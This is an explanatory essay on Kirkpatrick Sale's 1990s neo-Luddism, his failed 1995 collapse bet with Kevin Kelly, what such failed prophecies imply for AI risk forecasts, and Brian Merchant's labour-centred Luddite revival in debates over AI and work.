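# How Kirkpatrick Sale's neo-Luddism is invoked in later AI debates

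## Kirkpatrick Sale's neo-Luddism and the smashed computer

Kirkpatrick Sale is an American writer who became one of the leaders of neo-Luddism, a loose 1990s movement that criticised modern technology and took its name from the Luddites, English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century. In 1995 Sale published a history of the Luddites and smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on a New York stage. The same year he told an editor of the technology magazine *Wired* that industrial civilisation was certain to collapse. Some writers on artificial intelligence now cite him as a failed prophet. Others contrast him with the Luddites he admired, or liken campaigns to halt AI development to his movement. Sale made several arguments in 1995, and they are not all consistent with one another.

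The original Luddites were textile workers in the Midlands and north of England who broke machines between 1811 and 1813. According to History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*, the first incidents came in February 1811 north-west of Nottingham, where workers angry at the breakdown of a wage agreement entered workshops and removed the jack wires from the knitting frames, often hiding them in churches. This gained them nothing, and the raids turned violent after a mass meeting in March. The historian Kevin Binfield writes in a Murray State University account that talks between knitters and employers in December, some conducted through two Nottingham newspapers, failed to restore the old wages and piece rates. The raiders invoked "Ned Ludd", an apprentice who, in the legend that Randall retells, took an order to "square his needles" literally and flattened the works of a stocking frame with a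 hammer. Parliament raised the penalties for frame-breaking in March 1812. According to Kirkus Reviews (1995), the Luddites did some £100,000 of damage in fifteen months before the execution of fourteen ringleaders in January 1813 effectively ended the unrest.

The original Luddites had a narrower complaint than the word "Luddite" now suggests. Klein, writing for History.com, reports that they objected to the use of existing machines to cut wages and make shoddy clothing, not to new kinds of machine as such. The journalist Brian Merchant has since brought a similar labour-centred reading into debates over AI and work.

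### The label and the book

For about 180 years, "Luddite" was a marginal word for an irrational and violent fear of machines, according to Books & Culture. In 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a New Mexico psychologist, tried to rescue the word with "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto", written for the American magazine *Utne Reader*. She later recalled that people like her were "far more given to bold language" at the time (Glendinning 2012). In the manifesto, now online at The Anarchist Library (1990), she insisted that neo-Luddites are "not anti-technology", since technology is part of human creativity and culture, but that they oppose the kinds that destroy lives and communities. She held that all technologies are political because people build them to serve particular interests. She also argued that "I couldn't live without my word processor" is too narrow a test of a machine, and that one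 has to ask what is lost and by whom.

Glendinning then called for dismantling nuclear, chemical and genetic-engineering technologies, television, electromagnetic technologies, and computers. She wanted them replaced with technologies designed by the people who use them, on a scale that ordinary users can understand.

Sale came to the subject through environmental politics. He had co-founded the New York Green Party, and Utne Reader's *Kirkpatrick Sale* (1995) credited him with helping to spread terms such as "human scale", "bioregionalism" and "neo-Luddism" itself. He began his book on the Luddites in the autumn of 1992. He recalled in CounterPunch's *2020* (2019) that he thought people living through a second Industrial Revolution, brought about by computers, might want to hear about those who had suffered from the first. *Rebels Against the Future: The Luddites and Their War on the Industrial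 Revolution* came out in May 1995. Most of the book is history, and the rest applies that history to the present.

One chapter, which circulates separately as The Anarchist Library's *The Neo-Luddites*, surveys the movement and defines it very broadly. Sale included people injured by asbestos or pesticides, anti-nuclear campaigners, Indian villagers fighting dams, saboteurs from the environmental group Earth First!, and French farmers burning tyres over a trade agreement. At the far end of this range was a circle of writers and activists whom the Foundation for Deep Ecology had brought together in 1993. Sale also summarised Glendinning's manifesto in the chapter, principle by principle. He dropped her opening statement that neo-Luddites are not against technology, so his version of the first principle starts with "Opposition".

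Sale wrote in CounterPunch that the book met with modest praise, some puzzlement from the mainstream press that anyone would bring up the Luddites again, and enthusiasm among neo-Luddites, one of whom called it "the bible for our movement". The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews found it "rather odd", doubted that people today could learn much from the Luddites, and thought Sale was coy about what he would do. Ted Kaczynski, the mail-bomber known as the Unabomber, got his anti-industrial treatise into national newspapers the same year, and Glendinning later judged that this brought Sale's history of a crushed English rebellion more notice than it would otherwise have had.

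### Town Hall, January 1995

Sale's best-known gesture was smashing a computer. Bauerlein (1996), in *The Luddites are Back*, dates it to a forum held by the *Utne Reader* in January 1995, about four months before the book was published. Sale later described it in an interview with Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*.

Elon University's database of predictions preserves that description from the magazine's June 1995 issue. Sale stood behind a lectern at New York's Town Hall, with a computer in front of it and 1,500 people watching. He spoke for a minute and a half about what was wrong with the "technosphere" and how it was destroying the biosphere. Then he took what he called a "very powerful sledgehammer" and broke the screen with one blow and the keyboard with another. He told Kelly it felt "wonderful". He remembered the dust hanging in the air and applause from some of the audience,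 after which he bowed and went back to his chair. Elsewhere he tried to discuss what new technologies were doing to people, but here he had only four minutes and thought the hammer was "a statement better than anything else I could possibly say".

The speech, as Sale reported it, was about nature and did not mention wages or jobs. Nottingham knitters broke the frames that employers were using to pay them less, whereas Sale broke one computer to represent all computers. In *Against Technology*, Steven Jones writes about how the acts of an anonymous group of workers came to represent an individual's conviction against technology in general. Sale, alone on a stage with a hammer, is a clear example. Bauerlein called the act "strictly performance" and noted that no police came, whereas the British state had met the Luddites with 14,000 soldiers.

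Sale did not present smashing the computer as a tactic either. In an interview with Ron Chepesiuk, published in the American magazine *The Sun* in July 1996, he said he had wanted to make a dramatic point in a few seconds. Sabotage was not "the way to go", he said, and he knew nobody who thought that smashing machines would slow the spread of computers. He also distinguished damaging property from injuring people. He said the Luddites had public support while they attacked machinery and began to lose it when they attacked people. He had reason to be careful about this distinction. Bauerlein quotes his admission in *The Nation*, the left-wing weekly, that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views", though he thought the bomber's treatise was badly argued. He told Chepesiuk that neo-Luddites did not share the tactic of violence against people.

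The book is less clear-cut on both points. In the chapter available at The Anarchist Library, Sale writes admiringly of sabotage in defence of nature and calls the work of Paul Watson's Sea Shepherd society, which had sunk two Icelandic whaling ships in harbour, outstanding. His list of European sabotage includes a Basque attack on a nuclear station that reportedly killed two workers, and he mentions the deaths without distinguishing this attack from the others.

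### Four claims

In the book, the magazine articles and the interviews, Sale made four claims that are easily confused, though a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest. He said that people affected by a machine should have a say in its use, and that machines are brought in to save labour and so deprive people of their livelihoods. He also said that computers let industrial society do its damage faster, and that industrial civilisation is a catastrophe that will end in collapse.

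The demand for a say over new technology is the most modest. In an article for *The Nation* that he adapted from the book, and that Elon University excerpts, Sale wanted to put technology "on the political agenda" by asking of each invention what problem it solves, whether it will concentrate power or disperse it, and whether society can afford it. He gave Chepesiuk the example of a community that turns down a CAT scanner and spends the money on a preventive medicine clinic. The chapter in The Anarchist Library describes how municipal employees in the Danish town of Farum went on strike in 1982 for a veto over new technology. Their central union and the government refused to support them, and the strike collapsed. This demand doesn't depend on computers being bad, since a town could hear all the arguments and still buy the scanner.

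Sale was much blunter about labour, calling the idea that new technology creates jobs and wealth "hogwash" in a line from the book that Kirkus Reviews quotes. His fullest example was the American docks, where the longshoremen's union allowed shipping containers in exchange for guaranteed wages for life, and the workforce then shrank by 90 per cent. The economic historian Joel Mokyr gave the standard reply in *Man Vs. Machine*, his review of the book for Reason. Mokyr granted that almost every invention makes somebody worse off, including the knitters of Nottinghamshire and the cloth-finishers of Yorkshire, but argued that the mills made cloth cheaper and better for everyone else and that the average Briton gained. Sale's denial that technology creates wealth is hard to reconcile with two centuries of rising living standards. But Mokyr doesn't refute Sale's complaint about who loses from new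 technology, since he argues only that the gains outweigh the losses.

Mokyr divided the enemies of technology into victims and ideologues, counting the Luddites as victims and Sale as an ideologue. From Sale's own evidence, he concluded that the rioters were frightened, destitute men with local grievances and no theory of industrial society, and that crediting them with concern for the environment was an anachronism. By contrast, Sale and his colleagues did not seem to him to have suffered from modern technology, and some had done well out of it. MIT Technology Review similarly described the people who took up the label as writers and social activists, Sale and Glendinning among them.

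Sale had conceded much of this. In the chapter at The Anarchist Library, he wrote that the self-declared neo-Luddites held a "philosophical kind of Luddism" and that for the most part machines did not threaten their livelihoods. He also admitted that displaced workers had hardly resisted. He found a year of sabotage at a General Motors plant in Ohio and an attack on the presses of *The Washington Post* in 1975, but no concerted machine-breaking, even from the six million people who lost their jobs between 1988 and 1993. In *The Nation*, as excerpted by Elon University, he nonetheless counted the several million workers whose jobs had gone to automation or overseas as neo-Luddites, whether or not they had heard of the movement.

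Sale's claim about speed bears on computers in particular. "Modern technology enables us to do the bad things we're doing faster", he wrote in the book, in a passage that CounterPunch reprints. Speaking to Kelly, he made "two moral judgments against computers", which Elon University records: they help large organisations make money and produce things more efficiently, and in doing so those organisations destroy nature more efficiently too. These judgments amount to one objection, but a footnote in the book adds another, that computers come between people and the natural world more completely than other technologies do.

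According to Elon University's record of the exchange, Kelly objected that Sale was describing the centralised, uniform technology of the 1950s just as it was going out of date. Engineers, Kelly said, were now borrowing principles from biology to make machines that were decentralised, irregular and interactive. Sale answered that such "nuggets of the contrary" did not change the nature of the industrial system behind them. When Kelly said that people could make a wiser and more organic technology, Sale replied that this meant "using up the world's resources at a faster rate". The two were arguing past each other. Kelly was talking about how machines are built and Sale about what people use them for, and a decentralised network can move timber and oil as fast as a mainframe can. But Sale's reply about nuggets also meant that no counterexample could refute his view, since any benign technology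 would count as another nugget.

Sale could also be accused of relying on what he condemned. Glenn (1996), in *Beardless in Barnesville*, wrote of "publicity-seeking intellectuals" who typed their manifestos on laptops between conferences, though he named nobody in that sentence. Sale used a typewriter, but when Chepesiuk pointed out that computers had surely helped to produce his books, he agreed and said that one has to make compromises to get a message out. The chapter in The Anarchist Library treats this as a real dilemma, because Sale believed that each use of a computer instills its makers' values more deeply in the user. The inconsistency suggests that refusing computers was already close to impractical in 1995, even for someone who wanted to, but it does not show that he was wrong about them.

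### Choosing machines and awaiting collapse

Kelly told Sale that people would choose technology and civilisation in the end, and that the Luddites would be left behind. Sale's most reasonable argument, in the version that Elon University keeps, was his reply that the Amish look at each device, keep those that do no harm to family and community, and refuse the others. He called this "intelligent decision making" and said the Luddites had done the same. They worked with machinery in their own cottages and opposed only "machinery hurtful to commonality", a phrase from one of their statements.

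The rest of what he said shows little of that selectiveness. According to Elon University's excerpt, he wrote in *The Nation* that industrialism is "always a cataclysmic process". In the book he endorsed the view that the politics that produced a technology fix its character, so there can be no "good" automobile any more than a good bomb. He told Chepesiuk that the trouble went back some five hundred years to the scientific revolution, and when asked whether the world would be better off without the typewriter and the bicycle, he said "Perhaps." Someone who judges machines by their built-in character can still accept some and reject others, as the Amish do, but this makes little practical difference if nearly everything that industrial society makes fails the test.

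Sale's prediction of collapse makes his position still harder to sustain, because a community that expects collapse has little reason to hold hearings about scanners. He told Kelly that his optimism rested on "the certainty that this civilization will collapse", a remark that Elon University lists. In the book, on the page that Elon University cites, he wrote that if determined resistance did not bring industrial civilisation down, its own excesses would, "within not more than a few decades, perhaps sooner". In *The Nation*, he drew the lesson from the Luddites that the state will always defend industrialism, making "revolt futile and reform ineffectual", but his next lesson was that resistance is possible and necessary.

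Sale did connect the two halves. He expected alternative societies to find room after the collapse, and he told Chepesiuk he hoped neo-Luddites would have got their message across by then, so that survivors might build a "community-based, human-scale civilization". On that reading, the Amish are a model for life after the collapse, and the purpose of resistance is less to stop the machines than to leave instructions for the survivors. The view is coherent, but it depends almost entirely on the collapse happening. Kelly pressed him to say when it would, and the interview ended with a bet on it.

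## The bet with Kevin Kelly as a warning against predictions of doom

Sale had never put a date on the collapse of industrial civilisation before Kelly asked him for one in March 1995. He recalled in CounterPunch that he was stumped at first and then "blurted out" 2020, which had a "nice familiar ophthalmological ring" and seemed a long way off. Kelly produced a cheque for $1,000 and bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to what Sale described. Sale had about $1,000 in his account, and he wrote a cheque too. He was certain of doom, named the year and lost, which is a fair criticism of him but much weaker evidence about warnings of disaster from AI.

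### The terms and the ruling

Kelly bet against a convergence of three disasters: the collapse of the world's currencies, serious warfare between rich and poor, and large environmental catastrophes. Sale had just told him how to recognise each one, and Kelly quotes his answers in *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (2021). The dollar, the yen and the mark would be worthless, in a slump many times worse than the one in 1930. The poorest fifth of society would rebel, and poor nations would turn on rich ones. Australia might become unlivable because of the ozone hole, and most of Africa because of new diseases released by deforestation.

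Sale later remembered his forecast as better than it was. In CounterPunch in 2019, he recalled predicting that global warming would help make Australia and Africa unlivable and would melt the ice packs. The answer Kelly quotes does not mention warming.

William Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held the cheques and agreed to judge. By then Kelly no longer thought the result obvious. His post reprints the ruling Patrick sent them on 31 December 2020. In it, Patrick called himself an "originalist" bound by the wording of the bet and scored it in three rounds.

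Patrick gave the round on the environment to Sale. After a year of fires and floods, with the worst hurricane season and the highest temperatures on record, he found it hard to dispute that the world was at least close to global environmental disaster. He gave the round on the economy to Kelly with little argument, because the main currencies were steady, the Dow Jones index had recently reached 30,000, and unemployment was well short of a crisis even in a pandemic. He called the round on conflict a toss-up "with an edge to Kirk". The economic gains of China and India counted against Sale, while the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia, the anger of American blue-collar workers and the riots over police abuses counted somewhat for him.

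Sale was therefore slightly ahead on points. Patrick still declared Kelly the winner, because the bet's wording required the three disasters to converge and only one of Sale's predictions had clearly come true. He called the result "a squeaker".

The ruling was right, although Patrick held Sale to a stricter test than the bet's wording required. Kelly had said that the world would not be even close to a convergence of the three disasters, and it could have been close before all three had arrived. But it was nowhere near a currency collapse, so Kelly wins on the looser test too. In his own defence, Kelly set Sale a still harder test, asking whether the world was in full collapse at that moment. He admitted that "close" was a poor word to put in a bet. He also allowed that the environmental prediction was half true and that Covid-19 was the best evidence for it, but he thought the speed of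 the response to the virus showed civilisation working. He believed Sale had judged the problems correctly but underestimated people's capacity to deal with them.

### Sale's refusal

Sale did not accept the decision. Slashdot's *A 25-Year-Old Bet Comes Due* carries extracts from the journalist Steven Levy's *Wired* article about the outcome. "I cannot accept that I lost", Sale wrote, arguing that events had brought the world much closer to his prediction. He now compared the collapse to "a slow avalanche" that would eventually bury the village. Kelly warned him that history would remember him as a man who did not honour his word, but Sale doubted there would be any history.

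Sale had already partly retreated from the certainty he expressed in 1995. Writing in CounterPunch with about a year left in the bet, he listed record temperatures, 65 countries at war and $247 trillion of global debt. He conceded that the collapse had not come, but concluded that it "certainly does not seem impossible". That is a much safer claim than the one he had bet on. Predicting a slow avalanche is safer still, because the prediction has no deadline after which it could be judged wrong.

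Kelly offered Sale a double-or-nothing bet of $2,000 that the world would not be anywhere near collapse in 2045. He also forecast, among other things, that by then poverty and war between nations would be rare and renewable sources would supply most of the world's energy. Sale did not accept. Dave Karpf, an American scholar who has read through *Wired*'s back issues, wrote in 2023 that Sale admitted defeat after a year and agreed to send a cheque to Kelly's Long Now Foundation. Karpf gives no source for this, and Kelly does not mention a payment in his post, so it is uncertain whether Sale paid.

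### *Wired*'s two wagers

Patrick judged the bet by whether Sale's disasters had happened, but Karpf would rather ask which way the world had moved since 1995. Sale had bet that it would get worse on all three counts, and Kelly that it would get better. On that reading, Karpf believes the trend favoured Sale, since he sees more inequality, more social instability and worse environmental disasters than in 1995. He also asks why people who judge the doomsayers harshly should not judge "the prophets of boom" just as harshly.

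That is a fair question, and people can at least hold Kelly to his forecasts for 2045. But Karpf's reading is too generous to Sale. Sale said that civilisation would collapse, and many people who thought this absurd also expected worse weather and richer billionaires. The direction of change is also unclear on some measures. Inequality within rich countries can grow while hundreds of millions of people in Asia become less poor, and a judge would have had to weigh one against the other.

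Karpf is more persuasive about why *Wired* wanted this fight. The June 1995 issue ran a hostile 3,500-word review of Sale's book as well as Kelly's 5,500-word interview with him. By Karpf's account, no other book received so much critical coverage in the magazine's thirty years, although this one was, in its editor's words, "not a bestseller". In February 1997, the magazine published an admiring profile of the economist Julian Simon, who had also won a bet against an environmentalist. Karpf argues that the villains in both the interview and the profile are people who worry about technology and growth and expect governments to act.

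Simon's opponent was the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted in *The Population Bomb* that population growth would bring famine and scarcity. Hannah Ritchie explains the terms of the bet in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). In 1980 Ehrlich chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), and they put $200 on each. If the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.

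Simon was lucky in the decade he bet on. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet with recorded prices for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007, and Ehrlich won 61.2 per cent of the 98 periods. Karpf seems to be referring to this study, but he calls it a simulation and gives the figure as 63 per cent. The periods overlap and the data contain only about ten separate decades, so the margin is weaker evidence than it looks. The result also depends on the measure. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* uses the "time price", roughly the working time needed to earn the price of an item, and Simon wins in 54.2 per cent of cases.

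Ritchie found a fairly even split when she looked at each decade and metal separately. She still sides with Simon, because the prices of the five metals are not much different from those in 1900, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. She points out that both men held views about the long run but bet on ten years, in which a war or a recession can move prices more than scarcity does. Simon may therefore have been right about scarcity and still have won the bet by luck.

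Kelly did not need luck of that kind. No choice of year between 1995 and 2020 would have given Sale his worthless dollar.

### From Sale to AI

The Kelly bet could be used to argue that because Sale was sure technology would bring civilisation down and was wrong, people who now say this of AI are probably wrong too. This argument is hard to find in print with Sale's name in it. He would be an obvious example for accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, and for techno-optimists, who hold that technological progress does far more good than harm, yet no well-known text on AI from either camp seems to mention him. Strange Loop Canon's *Book Review*, whose writer disagrees with "almost everything that a neo-Luddite believes", retells the bet, but as background to Sale's books.

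Karpf comes closest to connecting Sale with the AI companies, but he argues in the opposite direction. He names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alongside Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as heirs to the old *Wired* outlook, which depends on casting critics of technology as villains. Karpf defends those critics in general, but he would leave Sale himself in "deserved obscurity".

The same argument is easier to find without Sale. Ben Landau-Taylor makes it in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), which mentions neither Sale nor the Luddites. He dates the popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War, when writers and statesmen expected the next war to destroy Europe. After 1945 the fears became more specific. People feared that "cobalt bombs", which nobody ever built, would poison the whole planet with radiation, and later they feared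 a nuclear winter. They also feared famine from overpopulation, the exhaustion of metals and fuels, pollution and global warming, and now they fear AI.

Landau-Taylor thinks that these fears follow a similar course. Scholars describe something that would be fatal if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, on much weaker assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat these predictions without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest, though no one has refuted the original argument. The twenty-five years in Sale's bet would fit this timetable well.

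On AI, Landau-Taylor accepts that the leading pessimists are more careful than their popularisers. After critics took its title for a prediction, "AI 2027" added a note that its authors' median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2032. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of the pessimists, deliberately gives no dates. This does not reassure Landau-Taylor, because a forecaster who speaks only of possible scenarios can never be publicly wrong. He thinks the pessimists still go from claiming that AI could destroy humanity to claiming that it will do so soon, and that their graphs and calculations do not justify this step.

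This is a better argument than the one from Sale's bet. Landau-Taylor writes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge on its technical merits, and he does not say that the AI pessimists must be wrong because earlier ones were. He explains why many people would believe in an AI catastrophe whether or not one was coming. That is a good reason to check the case for catastrophe more carefully, but it can't replace checking, since a real danger would attract the same activists and novelists. Landau-Taylor also writes that the technology of 2026 does not seem especially close to destroying civilisation. He may be right, but the history of cobalt bombs is no evidence for this claim about AI.

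Some of the dangers on his list also shrank because people heeded the warnings. Landau-Taylor notes that most wealthy countries made industry clean up its pollution during the 1970s, though he gives the credit mainly to industry's ability to solve such problems. Karpf gives more credit to the laws. He argues that if a threat recedes after the government adopts a measure alarmists demanded, that doesn't show the alarmists were charlatans. The ozone hole, one of Sale's examples, stopped growing after governments agreed on a treaty against the chemicals responsible.

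This defence does not help Sale much. Governments signed the ozone treaty in 1987, eight years before he predicted that the ozone hole might empty Australia of people, and hardly anyone adopted the rest of his programme. Industrial civilisation carried on much as he feared it would, but it did not collapse.

### How much survival proves

A failed prediction counts most heavily against someone who made it confidently. Suppose, with invented figures, that collapse by 2020 had a 95 per cent chance on one view and a 10 per cent chance on another, and that somebody began by thinking the two views equally likely to be right. Survival then had a 5 per cent chance on the first view and a 90 per cent chance on the second. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those two numbers. The odds on the first view therefore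 fall from even to 5 to 90, or 1 to 18, and its chance of being right drops from a half to about one in nineteen. Sale claimed to be certain, so his view should lose at least as much credibility.

The result is very different when the 10 per cent view is compared with the view that there was never any danger. Survival had a 90 per cent chance on the first view and a 100 per cent chance on the second, so even odds move only to 0.9 to 1. Someone who was undecided would now give the 10 per cent view a chance of about 47 per cent. Further survivals strengthen the optimist's case only slowly. If five separate dangers had each carried a 10 per cent risk and all had passed, the odds would be about 0.59 to 1. It would take 28 such survivals to lower the odds as much as a single survival lowered them for the 95 per cent view.

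Some people took Sale's side of the bet seriously without sharing his certainty. Traders on the Foresight Exchange, an online prediction market, for some time put his chance of winning at around 25 per cent. The world's survival does little to refute that estimate. If the estimate and the view that there was no danger started at even odds, survival would lower the odds in favour of the estimate only to 0.75 to 1.

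People who warn about AI differ in the same way. Anyone who declares catastrophe nearly certain by a given year will be in Sale's position if the year passes without one. But Sale's failure has little bearing, and perhaps none, on the view that a 10 per cent risk is far too high to run. His forecast for 2020, which he made up on the spot, was about currencies, class war and the environment. His mistake is evidence about AI forecasters only to the extent that they reason as he did.

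Nobody would be alive to see a forecast of human extinction come true, so people can only look back on such forecasts that failed, however dangerous the world was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence that the danger was low. The problem does not excuse Sale's failed prediction, because he expected the collapse to leave survivors who could have seen that he was right.

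Pessimists can avoid this problem by betting on something that should happen well before the disaster they predict. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, described a $100 bet over record temperatures between the climate scientist James Hansen and a sceptic named Ellsaesser. Hansen won within six months, when 1990 was the hottest year by all three measures they had chosen. Ellsaesser paid, but he said that Hansen had "lucked out" and did not change his opinion.

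A pessimist who bets on collapse also can't enjoy winning. Sale realised this before he wrote his cheque. According to CounterPunch, he remembered thinking, "If I'm right, nobody is going to win a bet in 2020". He also thought that if he was wrong, the dollar would not be worth much by then anyway. Whether Sale or any other pessimist accepts such a bet is therefore poor evidence of how confident they are.

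The usual remedy is for the optimist to pay first. The pessimist can use the money in the meantime, and pays back a larger sum if the world still exists on the agreed date. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in 2017 on whether AI would end the world before 2030, and Caplan paid upfront.

This does give the pessimist something to gain, but the bet then works much like a high-interest loan and reveals little about moderate opinions. Someone who puts the chance of doom within ten years at 10 per cent should be willing to repay about 11 per cent more than on an ordinary loan, or roughly one extra percentage point of interest a year. People accept worse terms for many reasons. The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay a debt he never expected to fall due. Sale handed over his cheque twenty-five years in advance and still would not agree that he had lost.

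## Brian Merchant and the return of the Luddites in debates over AI and work

About a month after his essay on the Kelly bet, Karpf wrote that "we should all be Luddites now" in a review of *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a history of the Luddites by Brian Merchant, then the technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*. Karpf did not mean that readers should follow Sale. Like Sale, though, Merchant set out to restore the Luddites' reputation and apply their story to the present. His book came out less than a year after ChatGPT and has become the usual reference for the Luddite revival, the effort to reclaim "Luddite" as a name for people who contest how companies use technology on workers.

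### Who the machines were for

Merchant describes the Luddites as skilled workers who used machinery every day and often modified it themselves. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman and Merchant (2026) discuss the "wide frame" that angered the stocking-makers. A craftsman knitted a good stocking in one piece. The wide frame let a less skilled worker make cloth quickly and stitch pieces of it together, which was cheaper, but the seam soon gave way. Merchant calls the wide frame a crude version of an existing machine. The change was that manufacturers with capital could now divide up the work, build factories and undercut the craftsmen.

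The manufacturers also ignored old statutes that required a seven-year apprenticeship in the cloth trades and set quality standards, arguing that times had changed. Merchant compares this to Uber, whose critics say its main innovation was a way around taxi rules. The cloth workers asked Parliament to enforce the statutes, set a minimum wage and stop employers from paying them in goods. There were also proposals to tax machine-made cloth to support workers. Parliament rejected these measures and repealed the regulations. Unions were illegal, and in Karpf's summary of the book, workers attacked the machines after the state had closed off legitimate ways of bargaining.

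Merchant sees the same contest in Amazon's warehouses, gig work and generative AI. The Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites* quotes him as writing: "Robots aren't taking our jobs. Our bosses are." In an interview for Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), he describes Luddism as "questioning who machinery serves". The slogan about bosses is only half right, since an employer who wants to replace a translator still needs a machine that can translate. But because Merchant focuses on employers, his remedy is to give workers a say in how employers use machinery, whereas Sale wanted less of it.

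This is far from the ordinary meaning of the word. Sophie Bushwick, host of the *Scientific American* podcast *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, mentioned the novelist Stephen King. After reports that an AI company had trained a language model on his books, King wrote in *The Atlantic* that he would not forbid it, and used a Luddite hammering at a loom as an image of futility. The investor Marc Andreessen uses the word in much the same way. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the Washington Free Beacon quotes, praises a "techno-capital machine" that has kept running despite "continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". Techno-optimists who want an opponent from history can use the Luddites, which may be one reason they don't invoke Sale.

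### A better standard-bearer

Unusually, Karpf compares Merchant with Sale by name. He writes that Sale tried something similar in 1995 and failed, partly through his own fault. He calls Sale "reflexively anti-technology", a "pastoralist Cassandra" who thought humanity was doomed unless it learned to live simply, and says the Luddites "deserved a better standard-bearer than they got in 1995". Merchant identifies the Luddites with "the claims they were trying to make upon society" rather than with machine-breaking. Karpf's examples of Merchant's modern Luddites, who do not live off the grid, are Chris Smalls, who led a union drive at an Amazon warehouse in New York, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models.

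Karpf also allows that a warning about the technology industry's power over workers may have come too early in 1995, because the industry then affected most people mainly through Windows 95, AOL and the Netscape browser.

The contrast is fair to Merchant but not entirely fair to Sale. Sale told Chepesiuk that a neo-Luddite calls for assessing what a technology does and resisting it "where appropriate". He wanted people to take "social-democratic control of our communities", and the Luddites he admired had opposed only harmful machinery. These are also claims upon society. Karpf wishes that Sale had made an argument like Merchant's in 1995, but Sale did make some of it. Karpf may have missed this because he read the book in college and does not remember finding it memorable.

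But Sale nearly always reached the same conclusion. When Chepesiuk mentioned people whose relatives were alive because of medical technology, Sale replied that ecologically these advances "have been a disaster", because longer lives in rich countries used up habitat and drove species to extinction. He thought the benefits of technology were "greatly outweighed by the negatives", which could only get worse. "Reflexively" is a harsh word, since Sale had a theory behind his verdicts, but it describes them well enough.

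The two men differ most over what would count as success. Asked for a time when society had handled automation well, Merchant pointed Bateman to the American car plants of sixty or seventy years ago, where workers on automated lines could buy houses and retire on good pensions. Sale denied that any automobile could be good. He also treated the dockers' wages-for-life bargain as an example of machines destroying work. On Merchant's principles, the bargain was poor for the next generation of dockers but reasonable for the men who signed it. A contract can settle Merchant's objection to technology, at least for a while, but it could never have settled Sale's, because he also objected to harm to nature, and sharing a sawmill's profits with its workers does not protect the forest.

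Merchant and Sale also read the history differently. According to an essay in American Scientist, Sale held that the Luddites were defending a traditional way of life and objected to the machine itself, while other historians see a labour movement with economic motives. Merchant mostly takes the second view but keeps much of the first. In NPR's *Get with the times* (2026), he describes clothmakers who worked with their families, sang to pass the time and took breaks to visit the garden. Sale mourned the loss of this way of life, but he blamed industrialism for it, whereas Merchant blames the factory owners.

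Merchant's book also has links to the 1990s. A passage that Karpf reproduces draws on the historian Theodore Roszak, who said that if the Luddites had never existed, their critics would have had to invent them. Roszak was a critic of computers, and his own book about them was subtitled "A Neo-Luddite Treatise". The Conversation's *What's a Luddite?* likewise goes back from ChatGPT to Glendinning's 1990 manifesto. The revival has roots in neo-Luddism, even where it has dropped Sale's prophecy.

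Even if Merchant's history is right in every detail and the stocking-makers had good reasons for breaking wide frames, it doesn't follow that people who now call themselves Luddites are right about language models. That depends on what the models do, who owns them and what workers can obtain by bargaining. The history has a narrower use in countering the assumption that anyone who objects to a machine must have misunderstood it.

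### Luddites in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the rehabilitated Luddites were appearing in established publications. The New Yorker's *Luddite Lessons* (2025) retold the attack on Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire and asked whether people could do better against AI than the weavers had done. In October the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *We should all be Luddites* (2025), which cites Merchant but not Sale. It asks readers to "refuse the fatalism of techno-inevitability" and calls on governments to regulate how organisations deploy AI as well as how companies develop it. It proposes rules on where employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers, along with strong protections for people in the industries AI disrupts.

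Brookings addresses this appeal to journalists, academics, policymakers and educators. Merchant focuses more on the people who lose work. He runs a series called "AI Killed My Job" in his newsletter, also named *Blood in the Machine*, and told Bateman that he had talked to hundreds of workers. Illustrators, translators and copywriters have been among the worst hit. Many illustrators used to pay the rent by making pictures for advertising agencies or companies' internal presentations, but clients may now accept an AI image that is 60 or 70 per cent as good. Translators now correct machine output, and employers justify lower pay by claiming the job needs less skill. Other workers suspect that managers keep AI "waiting at the gate" to discourage anyone from asking for a raise or organising a union.

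Merchant concedes that his sample is partly self-selecting, since people write to him because something has gone wrong. The stories show how employers can use AI to cut pay and weaken workers, but not how often they do. The comparison with shoddy stockings may also not hold for long. If AI comes to translate better than most professionals, critics can no longer complain about quality, though they can still object to who gets the money.

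Part of the revival has less to do with work. NPR reports that Luddite clubs are spreading on American campuses among students who are giving up smartphones, and that in June 2026 anonymous activists in New York organised a "Summer of Ludd" without social media. In July, Andi Zeisler wrote in Salon that it was time to reclaim the word "Luddite". She began with Senator Chris Murphy, who had told graduates at Wesleyan University to resist the technology companies' cult of efficiency and then assured them, "I'm not a Luddite." Zeisler credits Merchant with correcting the record, but she mainly argues that technology companies have looted people's attention and that getting it back means rethinking life offline.

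Here the revival's members are closer to Sale than they may realise. He complained to Chepesiuk that communication by computer was remote and faceless and drew people away from the meeting hall, the church and the pub. A student who puts away her phone for the sake of her friendships is acting on a similar objection, whereas the illustrators Merchant writes about are worried about being paid.

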